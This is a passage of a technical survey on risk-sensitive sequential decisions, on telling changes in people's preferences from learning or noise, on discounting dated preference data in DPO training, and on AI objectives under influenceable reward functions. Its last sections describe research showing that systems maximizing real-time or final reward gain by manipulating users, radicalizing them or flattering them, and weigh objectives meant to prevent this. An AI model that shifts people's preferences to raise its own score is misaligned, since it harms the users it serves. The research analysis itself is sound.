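But the resulting number is hard to interpret. The 4 is not the average of the worst 75% of results, which is 2.67 if the system gambles. Caution can also build up over many steps. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of earning 1 at each of ten steps. In the worst 20% of cases at any one step, it earns nothing, so nested CVaR at the 20% level values the whole run at 0, even though the system earns about 6.2 on average in the worst 20% of runs.

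Learning can be slow too. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove an upper limit on the reward their system loses while learning, compared with the best policy. The limit contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps and N is the number of possible next states that the system samples for each estimate. Even when N is 2, its minimum, each extra step doubles this factor. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit.

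A second remedy keeps the static measure but enlarges the state to include past results. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = max over b of [ b − (1/0.75) × E[ max(b − Z, 0) ] ]

Here Z is the total reward and b acts as a target. Once b is fixed, the system only has to minimise its average shortfall below the target, which is an ordinary expected utility problem. In the coin example, the best target is 10. After heads, the sure 10 has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the system takes the sure 10, as planned. If it had already earned 2 elsewhere, it would need only 8 more to reach the same target and would have no reason to avoid the gamble. The system therefore has to track its total so far.

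Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, show that for a broad class of static measures, the best policy requires no information about the past beyond this running total. Tracking the total makes the state space larger, and the designer also has to search for the right target. Chávez and Li's general bound on the number of samples needed to find a good policy grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps could require sixteen times as many samples, other things equal. The system's later choices are also harder to explain, because a user who knew only that it looked at the worst 75% of results would expect it to take the gamble after heads.

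The third remedy is to use exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a is the Arrow–Pratt measure. If the system has already earned s, then

e^(−a(s + x)) = e^(−as) × e^(−ax)

so past earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number and don't affect the choice. The system is consistent without storing its past results. In the coin example, it chooses the gamble both before and after the toss if a is below about 0.34, and the sure 10 both times if a is higher. Exponential utility is not a coherent risk measure in disguise, so it escapes the result that Shapiro and Li describe.

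However, such a system cannot become less risk-averse as it gets richer. Its choices also depend on the size of the stakes. With a = 0.2, it takes the gamble, but if we double all the prizes, it takes the sure 20. CVaR would rank the options the same way in both cases. If the system discounts future rewards, it also needs to know the date, because it should be less cautious about rewards that count for less.

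The last remedy is to accept that each later choice will be based on the CVaR of the outcomes still possible at that point, and to find the best first choice given those later choices. This is what a sophisticated agent would do, and it produces an equilibrium among the choices at different dates. The system will gamble after heads, so the game is worth only 2.67 beforehand, 0.67 less than if the system could commit in advance to the sure 10.

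Three of these systems gamble after heads if a is low enough, but they value the whole game differently. Suppose each can take a sure 3 instead of playing.

| System | Choice after heads | Value of the game before the toss | Offered a sure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR | Gamble | 4 | Plays |
| Static CVaR with an enlarged state | Sure 10 | 3.33 | Plays |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.1 | Gamble | 4.37 | Plays |
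| Equilibrium with CVaR | Gamble | 2.67 | Takes the 3 |

### Tests in trading and a lunar landing

*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) compares static CVaR with a method that chooses, at each step, the action with the best CVaR for the remaining rewards. In a problem with a last step, this method gives the equilibrium solution. It differs from nested CVaR, and Moghimi and Ku note that it generally produces policies that are optimal under neither the static nor the nested measure.

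The two tests were a simulated market, in which an asset's price tends to return to its average, and Lunar Lander, a standard task of landing a spacecraft, here with wind. The table shows each method's score on the measure it was trained for. Higher is better, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across training runs.

| Task and measure | Static | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, worst 50% | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
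| Trading, worst 20% | −0.21 ± 0.04 | −0.17 ± 0.03 |
| Lunar Lander, worst 50% | 4.12 ± 12.64 | −1.33 ± 29.33 |
| Lunar Lander, worst 20% | −13.51 ± 14.54 | −18.82 ± 31.68 |

The static method was clearly better in only one of the four comparisons. In trading, when both methods were trained to improve the worst 20% of results, the step-by-step method did slightly better on those results, but the static method earned more on average over all results (0.56 against 0.40). In Lunar Lander, the static method was ahead by about 5 points each time, but this is weak evidence because scores varied so much between runs.

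Another Lunar Lander result suggests that consistency was not the main problem. Moghimi and Ku's static method scored −8.07 on the worst 20% of results when they trained it to maximise the plain average, but −13.51 when they trained it for the worst 20%. They point out that a system trained only on bad results learns little from good ones, a problem known as "blindness to success". When they weighted the average and the worst 20% equally, the score on the worst 20% rose to −2.85. The average over all results was 31.70, compared with 22.28 when they trained only for the worst 20%.

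### Consistent policies and consistent preferences

A system can follow a consistent policy even if its risk measure, applied afresh at each step, would favor a change of course. Moghimi and Ku show how to find the risk attitude under which each later step of such a policy is the best choice. In the coin example, if the plan is to take the sure 10, the worst 75% of results are all of the tails and half of the heads. After heads, the system therefore acts as if it considered only the worst 50% of the remaining results. At that level, the gamble is worth 8, which is less than the sure 10. After tails, the level rises to 100%, which is risk neutrality.

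The system thus becomes more cautious after good luck, unlike a gambler who takes more risks with money just won. The same happens in one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, which starts with a mixture of the worst 40% and the worst 80%. These levels rise to 50% and about 87% if the system reaches the less promising of two states, and fall to 25% and 70% if it reaches the more promising one. The levels help explain the best policy once the system has found it, but they are not a reliable way to find it, according to work that Moghimi and Ku cite.

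Shapiro and Li show that a policy can count as consistent as long as no alternative beats it in every case. They construct risk measures for the later steps under which such a policy always remains optimal, by comparing it with each alternative only in cases where the alternative does no better. If the choice is between a sure 10 and a gamble that could give 8 or 20, we can justify taking the 10 by looking only at the cases where the gamble would give 8, or taking the gamble by looking only at the cases where it would give 20. Both policies are then consistent, each by its own measures. Because these measures depend on the policy, we can't use them to choose one.

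A system can also have time-consistent preferences but an inconsistent policy. Suppose it judges every plan by its worst possible result. A coin toss gives 0 on tails and a choice between 5 and 10 on heads. Before the toss, every plan has a worst case of 0, so planning to take the 5 counts as optimal, but after heads the 10 is better. The system's preferences are time consistent in the standard sense that if one option will be at least as good as another however the coin lands, it is at least as good now. Its policy can be inconsistent because improving some of a plan's results doesn't always raise the plan's value.

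Hammond's argument assumes that preferences must cover every possible decision tree. A designer building a system for one known task may only need a policy that the system will carry out, and static CVaR with an enlarged state provides that. Hammond's conclusion is more compelling for a system that will face many unforeseen tasks, since it needs a rule for comparing options in all of them.

### Systems that run indefinitely

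Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, doubt that strict consistency suits a system that never stops learning. A static measure with a fixed end date leaves out everything after that date, and one without an end date would require unlimited memory. They also reject nested measures, arguing that time consistency stops new observations from changing which of two options counts as riskier.

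This last argument goes too far. Expected value is a time-consistent nested measure, yet new observations often change expected values. A time-consistent system can reverse its ranking of two options after one observation, as long as it would not do so after every possible observation. The argument is stronger if the system's attitude to risk itself changes in a way its earlier measure did not allow for.

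Rojas and Lee propose risk measures without strict time consistency that a system can calculate from a limited stretch of recent experience. One takes the CVaR of the reward at each step and averages it over time. They tested it on a task with two states, a "blue world" that was better for a risk-neutral system and a "red world" that was better for a very cautious one. As they lowered the CVaR level from nearly 100% to nearly 0 over 50 runs, the system moved from the blue world to the red one. In 10 runs of another version, they kept the level fixed and changed the rewards, and the system kept finding the state with the better CVaR.

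These results show that such a system can follow a change in risk attitude, at least in a very simple task. But because it measures risk one step at a time, it treats losses spread evenly over a year like the same losses in a single week. The difference could matter a great deal to someone with limited savings. Rojas and Lee also gave the system its new risk level directly, but a system serving a person would usually have to infer it from her choices.

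## Telling a changed utility from learning or noise, and keeping up with it

When someone takes a safe option in January and a risky one in June, her taste may have changed, she may have learned more about her taste, or she may have cared so little that she picked almost at random both times. An observer predicting her next choice should treat the January choice differently in each case. If she picked at random, the January choice is as good a guide as the June one. If she learned, her taste is the same, but she knew less about it in January. If her taste changed, the January choice is out of date.

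### Valuations that drift in a predictable direction

Erik can foresee that he will enjoy roller coasters less at ninety, but someone learning about a fixed taste by Bayes' rule can't foresee such a drift. If m_t is her estimate of an option's utility at time t, then

E[ m_{t+1} | what she knows at t ] = m_t

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) uses this condition to separate learning from a real change of taste. If an observer can predict, from information the person already has, that her valuation will fall, then either her taste is changing or her initial beliefs about it were wrong.

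A single person's change of mind proves little, since the shopper thought it 60% likely that her valuation of bananas would drop from 0.8 to 0. But suppose 1,000 shoppers like her each try a banana. If their beliefs are right, about 400 will end up valuing bananas at 2 and the rest at 0, so the average will stay near 0.8. If only 250 end up at 2, the average falls to 0.5, and chance is very unlikely to explain the drop unless all the bananas came from the same bad batch.

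The shoppers may have been too optimistic about bananas, or they may have lost their taste for them. To find out which, we could look at people who have already eaten hundreds of bananas. They have little left to learn, so if their valuations are falling too, a change of taste is more likely.

The test applies to valuations, and a trend in choices can be misleading. Before tasting a banana, none of these shoppers would choose one over an apple for a single lunch, because an apple is worth 1. After a free slice, 40% of them would, although the shoppers' average valuation of a banana is still 0.8.

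A taste can also change without drifting. If the traveller's utility for Bangkok goes up or down by 0.05 each month with equal probability, nobody can predict the direction, so her valuation passes the test. A companion test can help here. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that the movement in a Bayesian's beliefs must on average equal the reduction in her uncertainty. If she gives a probability p to liking bananas, we can measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p) and each movement by the square of the change in p. The shopper starts with p = 0.4, so her uncertainty is 0.24. One banana takes p to 0 or 1, which removes all her uncertainty, and the average movement is also 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

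Now suppose her p swings between 0.4 and 0.6 every week. Each swing adds 0.04 to the total movement, but she never becomes any surer. After seven weeks the total is 0.28, which is more than a Bayesian who starts at 0.4 should expect, however long she keeps learning. If many people behave like this, they are probably not learning about a fixed taste by Bayes' rule.

They may still be learning about it in some other way. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied this test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that beliefs moved about five times as much as uncertainty fell. Measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the excess. *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* (Dorst) points out that political beliefs also drift predictably when people sort themselves into like-minded groups. Wage expectations and many political beliefs are about facts,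 so people can fail both tests without any change in what they value.

### What repeated choices can reveal

An observer usually sees a person's choices but not how she values the options. In economists' random utility models, the person knows her own utility function and picks the best option, but her choices look random to an observer who doesn't know it. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) extends these models to choices over time. In the extended model, someone's vote in 2016 helps predict her vote in 2020 because it reveals something about her political tastes, which tend to last.

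An observer with data from only one date can't distinguish someone whose taste evolves from someone who is gradually learning a fixed taste, but data from two dates sometimes make this possible. Suppose many travellers who value Bangkok at 0.7 in January choose it over a raffle with a 55% chance of Cardiff, then face the same choice in June. If they have spent the time learning whether Bangkok is worth 0.9 or 0.4 to them, 60% will choose it again, whereas none will if their tastes have changed and they all now value it at 0.4.

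Frick and colleagues call the required pattern consumption inertia: someone who chose one option over another must have some chance of doing so again. A learner always meets this condition. If she were certain to rank the two options the other way round tomorrow, her average future estimate would already favour the other option, so she would choose that one today. Frick and colleagues prove that, in simple two-period problems, inertia is the only restriction that learning adds to their general model of a forward-looking agent with evolving tastes. (They assume that there is some pair of options she always ranks the same way.)

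This makes the test weaker than it may look. Suppose 90% of the travellers' utilities for Bangkok fall to 0.4 and the other 10% rise to 0.75. The average drops from 0.7 to 0.435, a large drift, but the group passes the test because 10% of travellers still choose Bangkok. An observer could explain the choices as learning by assuming that the difference between Cardiff and Amsterdam matters 54 times as much to the travellers who end up at 0.75. The weighted average is then (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 54 × 0.75) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 54) = 0.7, the same as before the change. To rule this out, the observer needs a common scale for the two tastes, just as the shopper did for her candidate utility functions. The prices people are willing to pay might provide one, if money matters equally to them throughout.

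Marketing researchers often look for a different pattern, in which people who bought a brand last time are more likely to buy it now than people who bought another brand. Frick and colleagues show that this corresponds to tastes that tend to change little from one purchase to the next. In a simple case, each customer keeps her taste with probability α and otherwise draws a new one at random. If 60% of customers prefer brand X and α is 0.5, then 80% of those who bought X buy it again, while 30% of those who bought Y switch to it. Neither this pattern nor inertia implies the other.

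Choices can also change because beliefs about the world change. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, lets both tastes and beliefs vary over time, and assumes that the observer sees outcomes as well as choices. Suppose an employer hires from one group more often than another. If we also know how well the hires performed, we can work out whether the employer misjudges the groups' abilities or prefers one group. We have no comparable record of outcomes for testing someone's beliefs about her own taste, so a mistaken belief about her taste remains hard to distinguish from a real change in it.

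These models also require a lot of data. The observer must know how often people choose each option after each history, from many different sets of options, which in practice means treating many people as if they started out alike. Frick and colleagues also assume that past choices reveal tastes but don't change them, although they say their approach can be extended to habits. Pramanik drops this assumption for cases such as investors whose attitudes respond to what trades reveal about other investors' attitudes, and proves that the resulting choices can follow patterns that no model of the earlier kind can produce.

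### Changed answers about kidney patients

People also contradict themselves within days, and sometimes within an hour. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, held over up to two weeks.

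On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so less often when nearly all the differences favoured one patient than when four favoured each. Participants who took more features into account also changed their answers more often.

To see whether participants' reasons had changed too, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients. As with measures of risk attitude, random inconsistency would not make disagreement grow with the time between sessions. Disagreement did grow, but the correlation between agreement and time was only −0.12, so most of the inconsistency did not depend on how much time had passed.

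Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures:

- **Steady answers and steady models (147 people).** They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- **Steady answers but changing models (49 people).** They also narrowed their focus, but started with more features.
- **Changing answers but steady models (55 people).** They used many features throughout and weighed them in much the same way.
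- **Changing answers and changing models (153 people).** They used the most features, and the weight they gave to each moved a great deal.

The last group may have answered erratically rather than changed their minds. Erratic answers also produce models that differ from session to session, because each model is based on only 60 answers. The measure of how far the weights had moved was a running total of squared changes, which can only increase. It increased faster in this group, but erratic answers alone could cause that.

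The narrowing of focus is ambiguous too. Participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. They conclude that choices alone don't show which kind it is, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

The inconsistency makes people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. In three of the four sessions they tested, the model's errors for the last group also rose with the number of questions since training. The study covered only two weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so it is weak evidence of how doctors' views change over years.

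### Choices that become consistent without new information

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) found that people can become more consistent simply by facing the same choices again. They asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 sets of money lotteries, and showed each set five times. Participants learned nothing about the results until the end, when one of their 75 decisions determined their pay. They could decline to choose, but lost 50 pence or cents if that decision was the one that counted.

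| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit a single strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices fit expected utility theory | 24% | 40% |
| At least one violation of transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Switched between risk aversion and risk proneness | 36% | 26% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

The first and last rounds used the same order of questions, so a change of order can't explain the improvement. Participants received no new information, so they weren't learning as the shopper does from eating a banana. They may have discovered what they wanted by thinking about it or, as their faster decisions suggest, settled on a simple rule that saved effort. Either could produce a consistent ranking in the last round, so that ranking may not be the one that best reflects what the person cares about.

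Indifference explains some of the reversals. If someone finds two lotteries equally good, she can choose one today and the other tomorrow without any noise or change of taste. Allowing for this, Dohmen and Gerasimou found that 80 of the 308 participants had a single stable ranking across all 75 decisions. An observer who assumed strict preferences would have wrongly inferred mistakes or changes of mind for 46 of these 80.

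### How quickly to discount old choices

A system that serves someone over a long period has to act before anyone can settle whether her taste has changed. Suppose it has seen her choose tea over coffee 100 times. It scores each choice of tea as +1 and each choice of coffee as −1, and serves tea if the total is positive. If her preference then flips, the total after k choices of coffee is 100 − k, so the system keeps serving tea until she has chosen coffee 100 times. A common way to adapt sooner is to give old choices less weight than recent ones.

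Now suppose each choice has 0.95 times the weight of the one after it. After k choices of coffee, the coffee choices have a total weight of (1 − 0.95^k) / 0.05, and the earlier choices of tea have a total weight of 0.95^k × (1 − 0.95^100) / 0.05. Coffee has the larger weight when 0.95^k is below about 0.50, which first happens at k = 14.

The faster response makes the estimate noisier. After enough choices, a system with a weight of 0.95 is about as accurate as one that averages only the latest 39, and further choices don't make it more accurate. The table shows the effect for a user who chooses tea only 60% of the time before her preference flips. The last column gives the approximate chance that, after 100 choices, the system's estimate wrongly favors coffee.

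| Weight per step | New choices needed after a complete flip | Chance of a wrong estimate before the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 101 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 49 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19% |

The best weight depends on how often the user's taste changes and how erratic her choices are. For the participants in the kidney study whose answers varied while their models stayed the same, discounting older answers would mostly throw away useful data. A designer who doesn't know which kind of user this is could try several weights and keep the one that best predicts the newest choices.

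### Training a language model on dated preferences

Companies that train language models face this problem on a larger scale, because they collect people's judgements over long periods. In a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. The method assumes that each response has a reward r, and that people prefer response a to response b with probability

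σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Standard DPO assumes that each response has a fixed reward, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other. If the rewards differ by 1, for example, 73% of judgements will favour the response with the higher reward. If people's preferences have changed, DPO treats the disagreement between old and new judgements as random error. When most of the data are old, the model learns the old preference.

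Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the rewards depend on the date and discount old comparisons. Training then minimises

− Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

Here T is the present, t is the date of a comparison and γ is the weight per step. The quantity h measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If γ is 0.95, a comparison 14 steps older than the latest counts about half as much. If γ is 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

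Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best one for present preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of parameters, B is the total distance that preferences have moved and n is the number of comparisons. With d and B fixed, halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, against four times as many for standard methods when preferences are stable. The proof doesn't require preferences to change smoothly, but it does make several other assumptions:

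- Every comparison has a date, and each period supplies a similar number of them.
- The designer knows an upper limit on B.
- The original model's responses are varied enough to reveal every feature that matters.
- The trained model has a simple form, in which the score of each response is a weighted sum of its features.

The limit is useful only if preferences stabilize. If they keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the limit rises with more data instead of falling.

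The proof also yields a recommended value for γ, 1 − √(B / (dT)). In a simulation with eight parameters, 100 periods and a total movement of about 3.1, this is about 0.94. But Son and colleagues found that final accuracy was much the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, so the exact value may not matter much in practice.

They also trained Llama 2, a 2023 language model, on data with simulated changes. In some tests, one automated judge labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, the new method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than standard methods. When the change affected 70% of comparisons or fewer, or there was no change, the two did about equally well. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians.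 Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it, and adding the date to each prompt barely helped.

These conditions favour discounting because the later labels were correct by construction. In one group of tests, Son and colleagues also set γ using a formula that included the date of the change, which a company would not normally know.

### Correcting a system after it has acted

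A system that is still interacting with the user can find out about a change much faster, because she can tell it when it gets something wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that keeps notes on each user's preferences. If its notes don't make clear what the user wants, it asks before acting, and it revises them if she corrects it afterwards.

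Asking questions before acting doesn't help if the assistant is confident but out of date. Suppose its notes list Coke as the user's favourite drink, and after 400 of 1,000 requests she comes to prefer Sprite. The notes seem clear, so the assistant doesn't ask. Without corrections, it brings the wrong drink 600 times. If she corrects it, it makes one mistake and then brings Sprite. Liang and colleagues prove the general result for preferences that switch at most K times over T tasks: expected errors grow in proportion to T without feedback after acting, but only in proportion to K with it.

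Questions are still useful when the notes don't settle the matter. Each well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the chance of an error by at least m. If a fraction g of tasks is unclear and the assistant asks k questions each time, total expected errors are at most in proportion to

K + g × T × m^(−k)

For example, if 200 of 1,000 tasks are unclear, two questions with four possible answers each reduce the second term from 200 to 12.5.

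Both parts of the result about switches rest on strong assumptions. Errors grow with time only if the switches cause the assistant to handle a fixed share of the tasks using out-of-date notes. If the user had changed her mind after 990 requests, the assistant would have made only 10 mistakes. The proof also assumes that the assistant asks questions only when its notes seem unclear. An assistant that asked every time would discover the switch without any corrections, though few users would tolerate so many questions.

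Feedback keeps the error count low only if each correction reveals the right action and reflects a lasting preference. Suppose the user's favourite drink never changes, but on 5% of occasions she asks for something else on a whim. An assistant that rewrites its notes after every correction will bring the wrong drink the next time, which adds about 50 errors over 1,000 occasions. If it waited for two corrections in a row, it would avoid nearly all of these errors but make two mistakes after each real change instead of one.

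Liang and colleagues tested the assistant on simulated users, 40 with household tasks and 20 with online shopping. After the assistant had learned each user's preferences, they changed those preferences and let it adapt. The table shows how often it then succeeded on new tasks without any feedback.

| Assistant | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
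| Corrections after acting only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, an assistant that could only ask questions beforehand did worse than one with no memory, because it kept acting on old notes. But in shopping it did much better than the one with no memory, so questions can sometimes help a system adapt. Even with both kinds of feedback, the assistant failed about three times in ten, far more often than the proof would imply if one correction were always enough.

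Like the discounting method, the proof assumes that the system doesn't cause changes in the user's preferences. If the system's suggestions do change what the user likes, the system can make few errors per switch and still cause many of the switches.

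## What a system should maximise when it can influence a person's utility

An assistant that fetches drinks can please its user by learning whether she likes Coke or Sprite, or by getting her to like whichever is easier to supply. An objective creates an influence incentive if the best way to score well on it includes changing a person's preferences. Designers may create this incentive unintentionally. If they train a system to maximise approval, training will favour whatever raises approval, which can include changing the user's tastes.

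### A reward function that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has states s and actions a, as usual. It also has a set of conditions θ that the person might be in, with a reward function R_θ for each. The system's action affects both the next state and the person's next condition, with probability

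T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The condition θ covers everything about a person that affects how she rates the system's actions, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. The reward function for each condition can score any action, even one that the system takes while she is in a different condition, so one action can have several scores. If we included θ in the state, as we did for the traveller's changing taste, we would still have to choose which scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

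In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural condition. His reward functions in these two states disagree completely.

| Action | Score from Bob's natural condition | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

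Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each action by the reward function Bob has when the system takes it. The first push scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so pushing him at every one of H steps gives 100(H − 2). Leaving him alone gives 10H. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, by 20 to 0. Pushing him scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100. A system that maximises real-time reward will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever its horizon is longer than two steps. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward, because they add up clicks and each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

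Carroll and colleagues point out that, even if the numbers are right, we can conclude that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if the scores of his two selves are comparable. They also give an example in which maximising real-time reward goes against the preferences of both selves. A person's first reward function gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence. Her second, which she has after being influenced, gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Over ten steps, however, inaction gives a real-time total of 50, whereas influencing her nine times and then stopping gives 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

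The second reward function is the first plus 20, so by the usual test the two represent the same preferences. But maximising real-time reward favours moving her from the first to the second. A defender of real-time reward could say that the extra 20 is real happiness, but then both sets of scores must have the same zero point, as they had to for Aneri's two selves, and people's ratings of a system's actions don't establish one.

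### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Carroll and colleagues prove that the result for Bob is typical of long horizons. Their theorem covers cases with a finite number of states, no chance events and two reward functions, in which the person can't return to the first reward function after acquiring the second. In these cases, every optimal policy changes the person's reward function if the horizon is long enough and some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than any policy can without it.

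The reason is that influence has a limited cost, while its benefit grows with every step. If changing someone costs 1,000 in reward and then brings in only 0.1 more per step, it pays for itself after 10,000 steps. (The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who recovers if the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic does.)

A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives and prevents the system from finding strategies that take many steps. But it can also make the system overlook harm that its influence does later. Suppose a reader who trusts a news feed gives clickbait a score of 10 and proper news 6. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions her, after which clickbait scores 0 and news scores 1. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait, since 10 is more than 6. One that looks two steps ahead serves news first and clickbait second, for a total of 16, compared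 with 11 for the reverse order. With a horizon of ten, the best policy serves news nine times and clickbait only at the last step.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make users addicted, which it could not do in a single step. Designers who adjust the horizon to remove one kind of influence may introduce another.

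It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and the system's predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

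### Serving the first wish or the last judgement

A system that maximises real-time reward can raise its score by changing the person's reward function. The initial-reward objective avoids this by scoring every step with the reward function the person has at the start. With this objective, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural condition.

If a user starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that maximises his initial reward shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovers by chance, the system pushes him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering plates, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. A robot that maximises her initial reward has a reason to stop her from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would improve the team's score, because she might start to like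 handling onions.

Pursuing an objective can also change the preference it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He won't pursue it by himself, but an AI assistant can motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each further step −10. Suppose his initial reward function scores each of those steps 10. Ten steps are then worth 100 by his initial reward function and −100 by his later one. A system that maximises initial reward will keep encouraging him, however miserable he becomes.

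The final-reward objective instead scores the whole period by the reward function the person has at the end. Its rationale, shared with Witsenhausen's hindsight criterion, is that people often understand what they want better in retrospect. But the system can influence which reward function the person ends up with. Under this objective, it should influence Bob even over a single step, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes will give that step 100, whereas his natural self would give inaction only 10.

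Under this objective, the system should encourage the poet at every step except the last. He then returns to having an unfulfilled ambition, and looks back on his years of poetry with approval. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, since people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

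### Five other objectives

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid both lock-in and manipulation. It scores each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing. People can then change their minds, but the system gains nothing by changing them. The method fails for the poet because he would have kept his ambition without the system's help, so the system still encourages him. Natural-shift reward also gives up any improvement that a person could make only with help.

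The constrained objective goes further and forbids influence. The system maximises real-time reward, but only among policies under which the person's reward functions change exactly as they would without the system. This protects Bob and the poet, but a tutor that followed it could never make a pupil more interested in mathematics.

A system with myopic reward considers only the current step, so it can't gain from the later effects of influencing a person. It may still influence the person when doing so raises its immediate reward, as the news feed example shows, and it will be worse at any task that requires planning.

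Privileged reward uses a single reward function, θ*, that the designer considers correct. θ* might represent what the person would want if she were better informed and thought more clearly. If the designer chooses well, there is nothing wrong with the results, but the designer has to make the choice that the other objectives were meant to avoid. Maximising this objective can also move the person away from θ*, as it would if the designer chose the poet's ambition as θ*.

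Carroll and colleagues propose an objective called ParetoUD, which places two conditions on the system's policy. First, the policy must score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Second, no other policy that meets the first condition may score higher under one of those reward functions and at least as high under the rest. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. ParetoUD doesn't need a common scale for the different selves' rewards, because it never adds one self's score to another's.

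The table shows the best policy under each objective. r_t(θ) is the score that reward function θ gives to step t, and θ₀ and θ_H are the person's first and last conditions. Bob starts in his natural condition, and the reader starts in the trusting condition. Where several policies tie under an objective, the table shows the least desirable one.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | The poet | The news reader |
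|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Σ r_t(θ_H) | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News |
| Initial | Σ r_t(θ₀) | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × r_t(θ) | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Σ r_t(θ_t), with θ changing as it would under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
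| Myopic | r_t(θ_t) for the current step only | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait, then news |
| Privileged | Σ r_t(θ*) | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum: the two conditions above | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three cases, and both do so by choosing inaction. (For the news feed, Carroll and colleagues count serving news as inaction.) Inaction fails ParetoUD's second condition in Taylor's case, so Kanwal and Tran (2026) are not quite right to object, in *Constructive Alignment*, that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which would make the objective nearly useless. But one possible self who objects is enough to rule out a policy, and the more ways a system can change people, the more possible selves there are who might object. If Taylor could also become someone who resents all career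 advice, for example, the system could not give any.

### What happens when companies train on user feedback

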